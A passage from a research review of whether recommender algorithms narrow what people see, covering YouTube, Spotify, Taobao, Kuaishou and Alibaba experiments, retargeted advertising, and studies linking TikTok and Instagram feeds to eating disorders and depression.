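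The ranker changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Someone clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points. The shift would have been 25 points, from two in four to three in four, if the slant always favored the user's own side, but it follows the last video chosen, which may be from the other side. People's own leanings also mattered, since with either ranker they picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than random clicking would produce.

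Opinions barely changed, and most differences between the two rankings on a policy scale from 0 to 1 were too small to distinguish from zero. In one minimum-wage experiment, slanted recommendations made answers more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The opening video had a clearer effect on moderates, so the questions could detect persuasion.

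The fourth experiment directly tested whether rabbit holes change people's opinions. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences changed opinions no more than the constant ones did.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could have missed some effects. The experiments could reliably detect an average change of 0.02 to 0.04, but a large effect on a few people would produce a smaller average change than that. If slanted recommendations moved 2 percent of viewers by 0.5, half the length of the scale, and did not affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.01. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments also did not test the effects of months of viewing. The recommendations did not use anyone's viewing history.

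In a much smaller experiment, *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner varied how closely a whole news feed matched the articles each person had saved. They had people save at least five articles, then invited them back 48 hours later. Of the 166 who returned, about half got a feed in which 70 percent of the articles resembled their saved ones, and the rest got a feed in which 30 percent did.

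| | Mostly similar feed | Mostly dissimilar feed |
|---|---|---|
| Articles clicked, first visit | 5.85 | 5.75 |
| Articles clicked, second visit | 5.51 | 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with chosen articles, second visit (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.34 |

Clicks fell more with the dissimilar feed, but satisfaction didn't fall more, and interest in the twelve news topics stayed about the same. A ranker judged by clicks would favour the similar feed, although readers of that feed were no happier with what they chose.

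The evidence for the difference in clicks is weak. Kasangu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.045 and call the result not significant, although it falls just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The similarity score also gave 40 percent of its weight to how recent an article was, so the "similar" feed probably contained fresher news, which could have attracted clicks by itself.

### Bots that stop choosing

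In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made a comparison on YouTube itself. They explain why an ordinary audit can't show whether the recommender is to blame. Even if a bot that clicks on every recommendation ends up with partisan videos, a person who ignored the recommendations might have watched videos that were just as partisan, or more so.

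The study used the viewing histories of 125 American desktop users. Of these, 93 came from a group that watched a lot of far-right material, and 32 were almost entirely centrist. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube's ranker had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

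The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and larger for users with more far-right videos in their histories. By the study's estimates, 30 extra far-right videos among the first 60 would widen the gap by 0.06 to 0.09 on its partisanship scale, or about one standard deviation. The gap did not change steadily over the next 60 videos, which is evidence against a spiral. A test with far-left histories gave similar results.

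Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had watched a burst of far-right videos, meaning several close together. These people tended to watch more far-right videos afterwards, mainly because what they wanted had changed, rather than because the ranker overreacted to the burst. After a burst, the gap between the real person and the bots was wider than usual, because the person watched more partisan videos than the ranker was offering.

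Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube drops an old interest. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist user, whether the bots had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after 120, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones.

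This is good evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, make political viewing more extreme in early 2023. It is weaker evidence that the users' preferences were their own, because the real people had built their viewing histories with YouTube's ranker on, and those histories already included any influence it had on them. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers can't rule out that the ranker would have reacted differently at normal speed.

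The partisanship score doesn't measure the number of topics either. A ranker that replaced far-right videos with only cooking videos would score as moderate while still narrowing the feed.

The same design would suit the fitness viewer. Several accounts would replay her history up to the evening of the first three fitness videos. Half would then copy what she watched, skipped and searched for over the following weeks, and the other half would watch every recommended video for the same length of time. If fitness came to dominate only the accounts that copied her, her later choices caused the narrowing. If it came to dominate both groups, the ranker could have narrowed the feed without those choices.

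### Whether short trials miss slow change

Most of these results cover between half an hour and two months, and tastes may take longer to change. On Spotify, the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalised suggestions apparently left no lasting taste for a narrower range of podcasts. But Spotify's suggestions stayed fixed during the trial. When a ranker keeps learning during a trial, the effects can last for weeks afterwards, as in the sleep-reminder experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

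Researchers who doubt that rankers radicalise people often point to long records of real viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed YouTube users for many months and found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or during a session. Their viewing of these videos closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. Liu and colleagues describe other studies, which found that people often reached such videos through links on other sites and that viewers of extremist channels tended to be subscribers already.

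These records cover longer periods than short experiments do, but they can't isolate the cause because they contain what people watched and not what the ranker offered them. A person whose interest began with a recommendation may also later visit related websites, which would produce the same match. An average can also stay flat while a few people's viewing escalates. If radical videos rise from 10 to 60 percent of viewing for two people in a hundred and fall from 10 to 9 percent for the other 98, the average hardly changes.

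For music, long-term listening records suggest that the ranker, rather than the user's choices, narrows what people hear. Holtz and colleagues cite a study of Spotify listeners in which the music people found for themselves was more varied than the music the ranker suggested. Listeners whose range widened over time also came to rely less on recommendations. These findings don't establish the cause either, because people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

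Kalra's experiment offers a better answer because it combined random assignment with nearly eleven months of changed feeds. In surveys of more than 8,000 users after the experiment ended, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. But removing personalisation from adults who have used it for a year or more may not undo its earlier effects, so the experiment is not quite a test of whether personalisation can shape a new interest.

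Some short trials do find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Those who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Feelings towards opponents may change faster than opinions on policy, or hostile posts may have more effect than one-sided arguments about the minimum wage.

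### From politics to hobbies, dieting and gambling

The YouTube studies, the X experiment and Kalra's results on attitudes all concern politics, and for several reasons they may not apply to the fitness viewer.

YouTube changed its ranker in 2019 and said this had cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. That change may partly explain the pull towards moderate videos that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured. An investigator can't assume that a platform limits fitness or diet videos in the same way. TikTok treated the accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran very differently depending on their topic.

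People also tend to have firm political opinions before they open an app. Someone who has never thought about weightlifting or sports betting has a less settled view for a feed to overcome, so the small effects on policy opinions may understate how much a feed can influence a new interest. The Spotify results are closer to this case, because none of the listeners had played a podcast there before and the suggestions changed what they picked. However, the choice of a podcast category has low stakes.

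With dieting and gambling, the harm lies mainly in what people do, and a feed could lead someone to bet more often without changing their answers to an opinion survey. The harm may also fall on a few susceptible people, and an average over thousands of users would hide it. A trial on these topics would need to record behaviour, such as deposits or skipped meals, and recruit enough people already at risk to report their results separately.

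## Judging repetition in online shopping

Someone who finishes a fitness video may well want another the next evening. Someone who buys a washing machine probably won't want another for ten years, while someone who buys coffee will need more within weeks. In a shop, a purchase can therefore mean that interest in a product is over or that it will soon return.

A shop's ranker also has fewer reactions to learn from. In *OneMall*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the ranker behind Kuaishou's shopping pages. They note that people tolerate many kinds of video and leave plenty of positive reactions, while a purchase is a costlier decision that comes only after someone has seen a product and clicked on it. Even for the ranker's top ten candidates, the predicted chance of a click was 7.8 percent, and the predicted chance of a purchase was 0.24 percent.

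A purchase is better evidence of a real want than watch time, because a purchase costs money and watch time may reflect only irritation or inertia. But a purchase shows what the buyer wanted before she paid, which may not be what she wants afterward.

### A washing machine already bought

Suppose a shop's ranker scores each type of product by a customer's actions over the past 30 days, with 1 point for a click and 10 for a purchase. She compares fifteen washing machines and buys one. She also looks at two bags of coffee and buys one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

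| | Score before buying | Score after buying | When she will need another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machines | 15 | 25 | In about ten years |
| Coffee | 2 | 12 | In about three weeks |

The ranker should favour washing machines while she is choosing one. Once she buys one, they should disappear from the page, but the purchase raises their score, so for the next few weeks she sees more washing machines than coffee. Ignoring them does not lower their score, because this ranker counts only clicks and purchases. If she clicks on one to check that she paid a fair price, the score rises again.

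A better ranker could learn from its logs that people who have just bought a washing machine rarely buy a second. Even then, a reward based on sales could favour showing them more washing machines. If one recent buyer in a thousand buys another, perhaps for a parent, showing a €600 machine brings in 60 cents on average. Showing an €8 bag of coffee with a 5 percent chance of a sale brings in 40 cents. The shop therefore makes more in sales by showing the washing machine, although it is useless to 999 of every 1,000 people who see it.

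The type of recommendation also matters. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) cites research suggesting that "people who viewed this also viewed" tends to show substitutes, such as other washing machines. "People who bought this also bought" is more likely to show things that go with the product, such as detergent, which makes more sense after a purchase.

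### What Kuaishou's shopping ranker is rewarded for

OneMall applies the design of OneRec, Kuaishou's video ranker, to shopping. The reward for showing a product is

r = P(click) + 30 × P(click and purchase) + E

where E is an estimate of earnings that the paper does not define precisely. The weight of 30 makes up for the rarity of purchases. For the top ten candidates, clicks contribute 0.078 to the average reward, purchases 0.073 and earnings 0.098. A product that people like to look at but seldom buy can therefore still score fairly well.

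The model takes in separate histories of what each user saw, clicked and bought, so it has the information to learn that a user who has bought a washing machine is no longer looking for one. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it learns this or give any measure of repetition or variety. In live tests, the value of sales rose by 14.7 percent on ordinary product listings, 10.3 percent on shopping videos and 4.9 percent on live streams. Shopping videos were shown 15.3 percent more often, but clicks on them rose by only 5.8 percent. Some of the extra sales may have come from showing people more shopping videos rather than from choosing them better.

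OneMall also connects the shop to the video feed. To train the part of the system that judges which items are related, the engineers collected 12 million pairs, each made up of a product someone clicked on and a video the same person had recently watched at length. They left out news, comedy, dance, film and selfie videos, but kept fitness videos. If the fitness viewer's video feed narrows, her shopping pages could narrow too, showing more protein powder and resistance bands.

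Besides OneMall and JD's GenRec, *RedMall* (2026) describes another generative ranker for large-scale shopping.

### Shoppers who follow recommendations

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied whether recommendations reinforce shoppers' interests on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace. They started with five months of 2019 records from 86,192 users and discarded the first two months. They compared "followers", who clicked on something on at least 80 percent of the recommendation pages they saw, with "ignorers", who did so on at most 20 percent.

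A model placed every product in a mathematical space, with related products close together. The researchers used the average position of a person's first 100 clicks to represent their interests at the start, and the average position of their last 100 to represent their interests at the end. For purchases, they used the first and last ten. They grouped users with similar interests at the start, did the same at the end, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. A score of 1 means the groups stayed the same, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

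| | Followers | Ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between groups, by clicks | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Agreement between groups, by purchases | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Variety of recommendations at the start | 1.0945 | 1.0992 |
| Variety of recommendations at the end | 1.0882 | 1.0989 |

Followers' clicking interests changed slightly less than ignorers' did, but their purchases changed about as much. On a second measure, how well the original groups held together, followers were steadier in purchases too. Ge and colleagues conclude that there is an echo chamber in clicks and a weaker one in purchases. They suggest this is because people can buy only what they can afford, whereas they can click on whatever interests them. The same pattern would appear if people stopped needing a product once they had bought it, since someone who has just bought a washing machine will spend their money on something else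 next.

The effects are very small. The variety of followers' recommendations fell by 0.6 percent, and all the agreement scores are close to 0, so most people's interests shifted a lot over the three months whether or not they followed recommendations. The researchers also did not assign people to the two groups. People whose tastes were already steady may get better recommendations and click on more of them. The tiny p-values, some below 10⁻⁵⁰, are misleading because they come from drawing 50 overlapping samples of the same users.

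### Bestsellers and individual baskets

A ranker can narrow what a whole market buys without narrowing what each person buys. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) illustrates the market-wide narrowing with a model of two products. Without recommendations, 70 percent of purchases would go to product A and 30 percent to product B. The ranker recommends whichever has sold more, and customers accept the recommendation half the time. If A stays ahead, its share settles at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 85 percent. If B gets ahead through early luck, its share settles at 65 percent, even though most customers would have chosen A without recommendations. This happens about 27 percent of the time in the model.

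Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all the sales. A standard ranker that recommends what similar customers bought raised the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81. A version that gave popular products less weight still raised it to 0.74. The simulated customers could buy the same product repeatedly, so the result fits coffee or music better than washing machines.

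Lee and Hosanagar tested product recommendations on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer for two weeks in August 2013. Of 1.14 million visitors, 77 percent saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel based on either what other people had viewed or what other people had bought. Both panels concentrated sales. With the purchase-based panel, the five best-selling types of product made up 14.5 percent of purchases, compared with 10.0 percent without recommendations.

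Individual shoppers showed no consistent narrowing, and some evidence suggested broadening. With the purchase-based panel, each of the five leading product types shared buyers with 52 other types on average, up from 36. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people did explore, but similar people explored the same things. Less popular products also sold more, though their share of the market fell. But the evidence on individuals is limited, because only 1.5 percent of visitors bought anything and most of those bought a single item.

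In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and colleagues describe an experiment involving 555,800 Alibaba customers. For a randomly chosen group, the home page still recommended products but stopped using personal data to choose them. The recommendations became more concentrated on certain products. Clicks on recommended products were 75 percent lower than in the control group and the value of purchases was 81 percent lower, according to a summary of the same title from Sun's business school, USC Marshall (2023). The purchase figure may cover only purchases made through the home page. Small and specialised sellers lost the most.

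Lee and Hosanagar found that sales in Canada were more concentrated with recommendations than without them. Sun and colleagues found that Alibaba's personalised recommendations were spread more widely than impersonal ones. These results are compatible because the studies had different baselines. Fleder and Hosanagar had expected this, writing that a ranker may reduce variety compared with no recommendations but increase it if it replaces a bestseller list.

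The fall in purchases suggests that Alibaba's personalised page had mostly been showing people things they already wanted. But this result, like that of Kalra's trial on TipTop, can't show whether earlier recommendations had helped create those wants.

### Advertisements that follow people around

Retargeting means showing people ads for a shop they recently visited online. Navdeep Sahni and Sridhar Narayanan tested it on more than 230,000 visitors to BuildDirect.com, which sells home-improvement products. They set different limits, including zero, on how many ads each person could see in four weeks, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *With “Retargeted” Advertising, Sooner Is Better Than Later*.

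The ads brought 14.6 percent more people back to the site. They worked best soon after the first visit, and seeing ads in the first week made people respond more to later ones. Among people who had already put something in their basket, the increase was only 5.4 percent, perhaps because many of them would have returned anyway. Everyone in the experiment had shown an interest before the ads began, so it provides little evidence about whether repetition can create interest.

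Advertisers want to know how many times they can show an ad before the response peaks. A commonly quoted limit is four. Conick's *Retargeted Ads Work* takes this number from an industry survey in which people said they often became irritated after seeing a retargeted ad more than four times. People can be irritated by an ad without buying less, so the survey doesn't show when the response peaks and starts to fall.

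A single limit on the number of ads would probably be wrong, because timing also matters. Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, randomly varied when people saw online ads and found that they were more likely to buy the product if the ads were spread out than if they came close together. A limit of ten ads a month could therefore work well if the ads appear every three days but badly if they all appear in one evening. To find the peak, an advertiser needs to randomize both the limit and the spacing.

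Over longer periods, people can learn to ignore ads altogether. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google measured this "ads blindness" on its search pages. Simply comparing people who see many ads with people who see few mixes two effects, because the first group has both more ads to click on and more experience of ads. The researchers therefore showed the groups different ads for about three months, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned.

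The researchers also showed the new ads to a fresh random group each day to follow the learning as it happened. These people saw the same ads that day as the long-term group but had almost no earlier experience of them. Across ten changes to Google's system, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people clicked less after seeing irrelevant ads or ads that led to poor pages, and more after seeing good ones. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. It did so despite an obvious short-term reason not to, which makes the finding more credible.

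Satiation usually fades after a break, but learned blindness may not, because someone who expects ads to be useless has no reason to change her mind until she notices better ones. Similarly, weeks of seeing washing machines recommended could teach a customer to skip a shop's recommendations for everything else. A test that counted only washing machine sales would miss this harm. However, Google studied search ads, and nobody has shown that learned blindness carries over to product recommendations.

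### Whether repetition follows interest or creates it

The evidence suggests that repetition in shopping mostly follows interest, and often continues after the interest has ended. Taobao's followers became only slightly more settled in what they clicked on, and hardly more settled in what they bought. Retargeting speeds up or revives an interest that people have already shown. People respond less to ads as they are repeated if the ads are poor, but the best evidence for this concerns advertising in general, not one product shown repeatedly.

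This conclusion is weakest for clothes, cosmetics and hobby equipment, where one purchase can lead to another. A person who buys running shoes may then want a watch, a vest and a second pair. A shop could use Google's method to test whether the ranker contributes to this. It would randomly vary how often people see a type of product, then show everyone the same page. It would also need to record returns and regret, since a sale counts as a success even if the buyer wishes she hadn't bought the product.

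For a single customer, the date of purchase helps in judging repetition. If her page still shows washing machines weeks after she bought one, and she clicks on none of them, the ranker is responding to an interest that has ended. The date helps less with running gear, because she may keep clicking and buying after her first purchase.

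## Measuring what a one-topic feed does to mood and health

A shopper who keeps seeing washing machines loses little more than space on a page, but a repetitive video feed could do more harm. Suppose the fitness viewer has slept less and felt worse about her body since her feed changed.

Some of the videos may be harmful in themselves, so that even one clip of a trainer praising skipped meals would make a viewer feel worse. Or each video may be harmless alone, and the harm comes from seeing sixty of them in a week. In the first case, a more varied feed helps only because it contains fewer harmful clips, whereas in the second the variety itself helps.

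People who see fifty dieting videos get more harmful content as well as more repetition than people who see five, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of content and repetition. A cleaner test would show two groups the same 200 videos, fifty of them about dieting. One group would see the fifty in a row, and the other would see them scattered among the rest.

| Possible harm | How to measure it | Result that would point to repetition |
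|---|---|---|
| Rumination, or going over the same distressing thoughts | Questions the next day about how often the subject came back to mind | The thoughts return more often after the block |
| A distorted sense of what is normal | Guesses at, say, how many women in 100 count calories, compared with survey figures | Guesses are further off after the block |
| Boredom | One-question ratings during viewing | Boredom rises during the block and drops when the subject changes |
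| Loss of control over time | Planned and actual viewing time, or an addiction questionnaire | People overrun their plans by more when the videos come in a block |
| Harm from the content itself | Mood or body satisfaction before and after viewing | Both groups feel equally bad, and a single video already has an effect |

Published studies rarely vary the arrangement. Most show either that harmful content has an effect or that unwell people see more of it.

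### What a few minutes of harmful content can do

In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg showed young women seven to eight minutes of TikTok videos promoting anorexia, and the women's satisfaction with their bodies fell. PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos* reports that it also fell in the control group, which watched videos unrelated to bodies or weight. Watching any TikTok videos may lead people to compare themselves with others, or people may just give lower ratings the second time they answer. Either way, only the difference between the groups measures the effect of the content.

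Fitness videos can have a similar effect. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews an experiment on "fitspiration", videos meant to inspire people to exercise. The experiment suggested that these videos affect body image by making viewers compare their own bodies with those on the screen.

Longer exposure doesn't necessarily show an effect of repetition. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) examined people after a week of mostly positive or mostly negative short videos, and the two feeds affected their emotions very differently. Both feeds were one-sided, so the difference must come from the videos' content.

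### The feeds of people who are unwell

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders, three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the people with eating disorders received 146 percent more videos about appearance, 142 percent more about exercise and 335 percent more about dieting than the healthy group. Yet they were only slightly more likely to like or otherwise actively engage with dieting videos.

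In their later review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the ranker was responding to passive signals such as watch time. If so, the result fits the rival explanation that distressed people seek out distressing material, because people with eating disorders may have lingered on dieting videos without tapping "like". Researchers could test this by using donated histories to compare ill and healthy users who had lingered equally long on earlier dieting videos. If the ill users were still shown more dieting videos, their own viewing could not fully explain the result.

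The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so heavier use can't explain the difference in their health. But the people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop, and they compared their appearance with other people's on TikTok far more often. This last difference was 0.86 standard deviations, so roughly four in five of them would score above the average healthy user.

If repetition makes people more ill, those who receive harmful videos most often should have the worst symptoms. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, looked for this pattern in 42 people with eating disorders, probably the same ones. On average they received 5,871 videos in a month, of which 39 carried hashtags that promote eating disorders. The share of these videos in a person's feed had almost no correlation (0.08) with how severe their symptoms were.

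This is weak evidence against an effect of dose. With 42 people, the researchers had only an even chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and everyone in the study was already ill. Also, for half of the participants, at most about 3 videos in 1,000 carried these hashtags, so openly harmful videos had not taken over their feeds. Hashtags miss a lot, though, and ordinary dieting and fitness clips may matter more because there are so many of them.

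Meta found a similar pattern among teenagers on Instagram. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* describes the internal study, which Reuters reported in October 2025. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then manually sampled the posts they had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5 percent of posts showed bodies prominently, included judgments about body types or dealt with disordered eating, compared with 3.3 percent for the other teenagers. The 223 also saw about twice as much other provocative material, such as risky behaviour and cruelty (27 percent compared with 13.6 percent).

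Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts or the bad feelings came first, since teenagers who feel bad about themselves may look for such posts. The survey question is also a problem because it asked about feeling bad after using Instagram, and a teenager who sees many bodies there may be quicker to blame the app for a feeling she would have had anyway. Even in the unhappy group, about nine posts in ten were about something else, so the study is better evidence about moderately higher exposure than about a one-topic feed.

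To study depression, Carole Leung and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas also measured brain activity while people watched videos. epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Sixty young adults recruited from psychology courses watched videos from their own TikTok or Instagram accounts and videos that the apps had shown to new accounts with no history. The researchers used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to compare the left and right frontal regions. Relatively greater activity on the right indicates more negative emotional processing.

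Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive and more negative videos about friendship and romance in their feeds, even after the researchers allowed for screen time. These participants also showed the negative brain pattern, but only while watching their own feeds. Across the whole group, personal feeds produced no more negative processing than the general videos, and participants said they liked their own feeds better.

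The depressed students may have shaped their feeds by lingering on sad videos, so the study can't show that the feeds made them depressed. Researchers could learn more by having the students swap feeds. If students with few symptoms showed the same brain pattern while watching a depressed student's feed, the videos would be the cause. If only the depressed students showed it, the pattern would depend on the viewer.

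### How much of this people choose

Users clearly choose some of the negative content they see. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content* (Hasan, Epping and colleagues, 2025), 838 people used a simulated version of Twitter. Some posts expressed the unrealistic, overly negative thoughts that are common in depression. People with more depressive symptoms tended to prefer those posts more than people with fewer symptoms did.

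Hedrih (2026) reports in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* that about one in three English secondary school pupils had come across self-harm content in the past month, and that most had never looked for it. Lingering on videos remains a possible cause of this exposure, because a pupil who paused over a few sad videos might then receive worse ones without searching for anything.

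Test accounts have no moods, so they can show how far lingering on videos changes a feed by itself. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for ones such as "depression help". Each account then watched 40 recommended videos a day, following one of three rules.

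| What the account did | Mental health videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them for 25 extra seconds and skipped the rest | About 45% |
| Watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped them and watched the rest for longer | 11–13% |

Extra watching, without any likes or follows, filled nearly half the feed with mental health content. Searches hardly changed that amount, but they did change the mix. Among accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. The "harmful" label covered topics from suicide and self-harm to relentless positivity and self-diagnosis. A language model applied the labels, which matched a human checker's only moderately well.

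Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, since mental health videos never disappeared even from accounts that avoided them. Their design can't quite establish this, because every account searched for mental health content. An account that had never searched might also have received some of these videos, because the topic is very common on TikTok.

Selection and exposure can therefore both occur in the same feed. For the user's health, it matters whether the extra videos the ranker supplies make her feel worse.

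### Mood and browsing in both directions

Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested whether negative material lowers mood and whether people then choose more of it. In their first two studies, 734 adults browsed the web freely, for 20 minutes a day over five days or for 30 minutes once, and then submitted their browsing histories. A program scored each page by how negative its words were.

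People who read more negative pages reported worse mental health, but the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.14), so browsing accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in symptoms. People in a worse mood before browsing chose slightly more negative pages. Those who read more of them also felt slightly worse afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier mood.

The third study was an experiment with 102 people. Each read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones, and the negative pages clearly lowered mood. After accounting for earlier mood, age and gender, the type of page people had read explained about 15 percent of the remaining variation in later mood. Participants then browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages chose more negative pages than those who had read the neutral ones, by 0.44 standard deviations.

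The rival explanation can't explain the drop in mood, because participants didn't choose the first two pages. The evidence that low mood changes browsing is weaker. Reading two grim pages can change what someone is curious about as well as how they feel. For example, a person who has just read about a disease may look it up. Lowering people's mood another way, such as with sad music, would show whether low mood alone changes browsing.

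The self-reinforcing loop that Kelly and Sharot describe seems likely to fade on its own, judging by their numbers. The assigned pages were about 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average, while the pages people then chose were less than half a standard deviation more negative than the control group's. The two figures use different standard deviations, so the comparison is rough. If the effect shrank this much with each round of browsing, mood would soon recover. A ranker could keep the loop going by responding to each slightly more negative choice with a lot of similar material. The experiment had no ranker, and the analysis covered text on web pages, not videos in a feed.

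### Comfort, and feeling trapped

People also linger on mental health videos because the videos help them. Amy Russell, who told the Washington Post that she couldn't get ADHD videos off her feed, at first felt understood by them. After two years she saw a doctor, and she says the diagnosis and treatment changed her life for the better. Later the videos became stranger and less trustworthy, according to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But another user, a woman with obsessive compulsive disorder, stopped using the app for a while because videos about her symptoms were making the symptoms worse, and tapping "Not interested" no longer seemed to work.

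Interviews with young people show the same mixture of help and harm. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, spoke to 17 people in Britain aged 18 to 25 who had experience of disordered eating. TikTok can make such people feel less alone, but some said that watching one recovery video had led to a run of harmful ones. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports similar accounts from 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, participants said that material linked to an old difficulty kept appearing after their circumstances had changed, which left them feeling "stuck".

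These interviews show what being trapped is like, but not how common it is, since the researchers chose people with relevant experience. Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 popular TikTok posts with eating disorder recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce the illness, such as calorie counts or images of very thin bodies. Among their 42 participants, those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how many videos each person received in total. Some people may look for both, but a person who wants only recovery videos would have trouble avoiding the others.

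These accounts fit the Post's finding that it takes more skips to get rid of mental health videos than videos about cats or politics. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota, whose research describes a "runaway train" of mental health content on TikTok, suggests that people who watch it may stay longer or spend more, or that the effect is unintended. The computer scientist Laura Edelson suggests instead that people want this topic only sometimes. If Russell usually watches one ADHD video in three, two skips in a row don't mean that she has lost interest, so it makes sense for a ranker to discount them. InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?* reports that skincare is also harder to get rid of than politics, so a topic doesn't need to be distressing to persist.

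A feed about one condition may also distort a person's idea of what is normal. The psychiatrist Anthony Yeung examined 100 top TikTok videos about ADHD and found about half misleading. Clinicians told the Post that such videos present common quirks as signs of illness, and one popular creator agreed that any one of his videos probably applies to many people without ADHD. A viewer who sees hundreds of them could easily conclude that ordinary forgetfulness is a symptom.

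Misleading content could produce that mistake without any narrowing. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating narrowness. When an algorithm controlled what people saw about a subject they knew nothing about, they explored only a small part of the available information and learned less well. The experiment did not test whether a narrow feed lowers mood.

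### Boredom and lost time

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be absorbed in something and failing. It differs from satiation with a topic, because someone who is sick of fitness videos may happily watch one about cooking. In experiments published in 2024, the psychologists Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht found that people switch between videos to escape boredom, but switching tends to make them more bored. A narrow feed could therefore bore the fitness viewer indirectly, if another workout makes her swipe sooner. But a varied feed might bore her as much if she swiped through it just as fast. To attribute her boredom to repetition, an investigator would need to compare her boredom ratings for narrow and varied feeds when she swipes through both at the same speed.

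Loss of control is common among heavy users, though studies seldom connect it to any one topic. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* classified 27 percent of its TikTok users as highly likely to be addicted. The people with eating disorders who found TikTok hard to leave offer a better clue to whether the topic matters, because they spent no more time there than healthy users but saw different content. However, their illness could by itself make it harder to stop.

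A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, published in *Pediatrics*, suggests that addiction-like social media use and depressive symptoms reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports that anxiety showed no such cycle. The study examined how adolescents use social media, not how varied their feeds are, so it doesn't show whether a narrow feed contributes.

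### Designs that can tell selection from exposure

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether engagement with a feed leads to symptoms or symptoms lead to engagement. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, proposed that engagement leads to more recommendations, then to more comparison with others, and finally to symptoms. The same survey answers would also fit a sequence that starts with symptoms.

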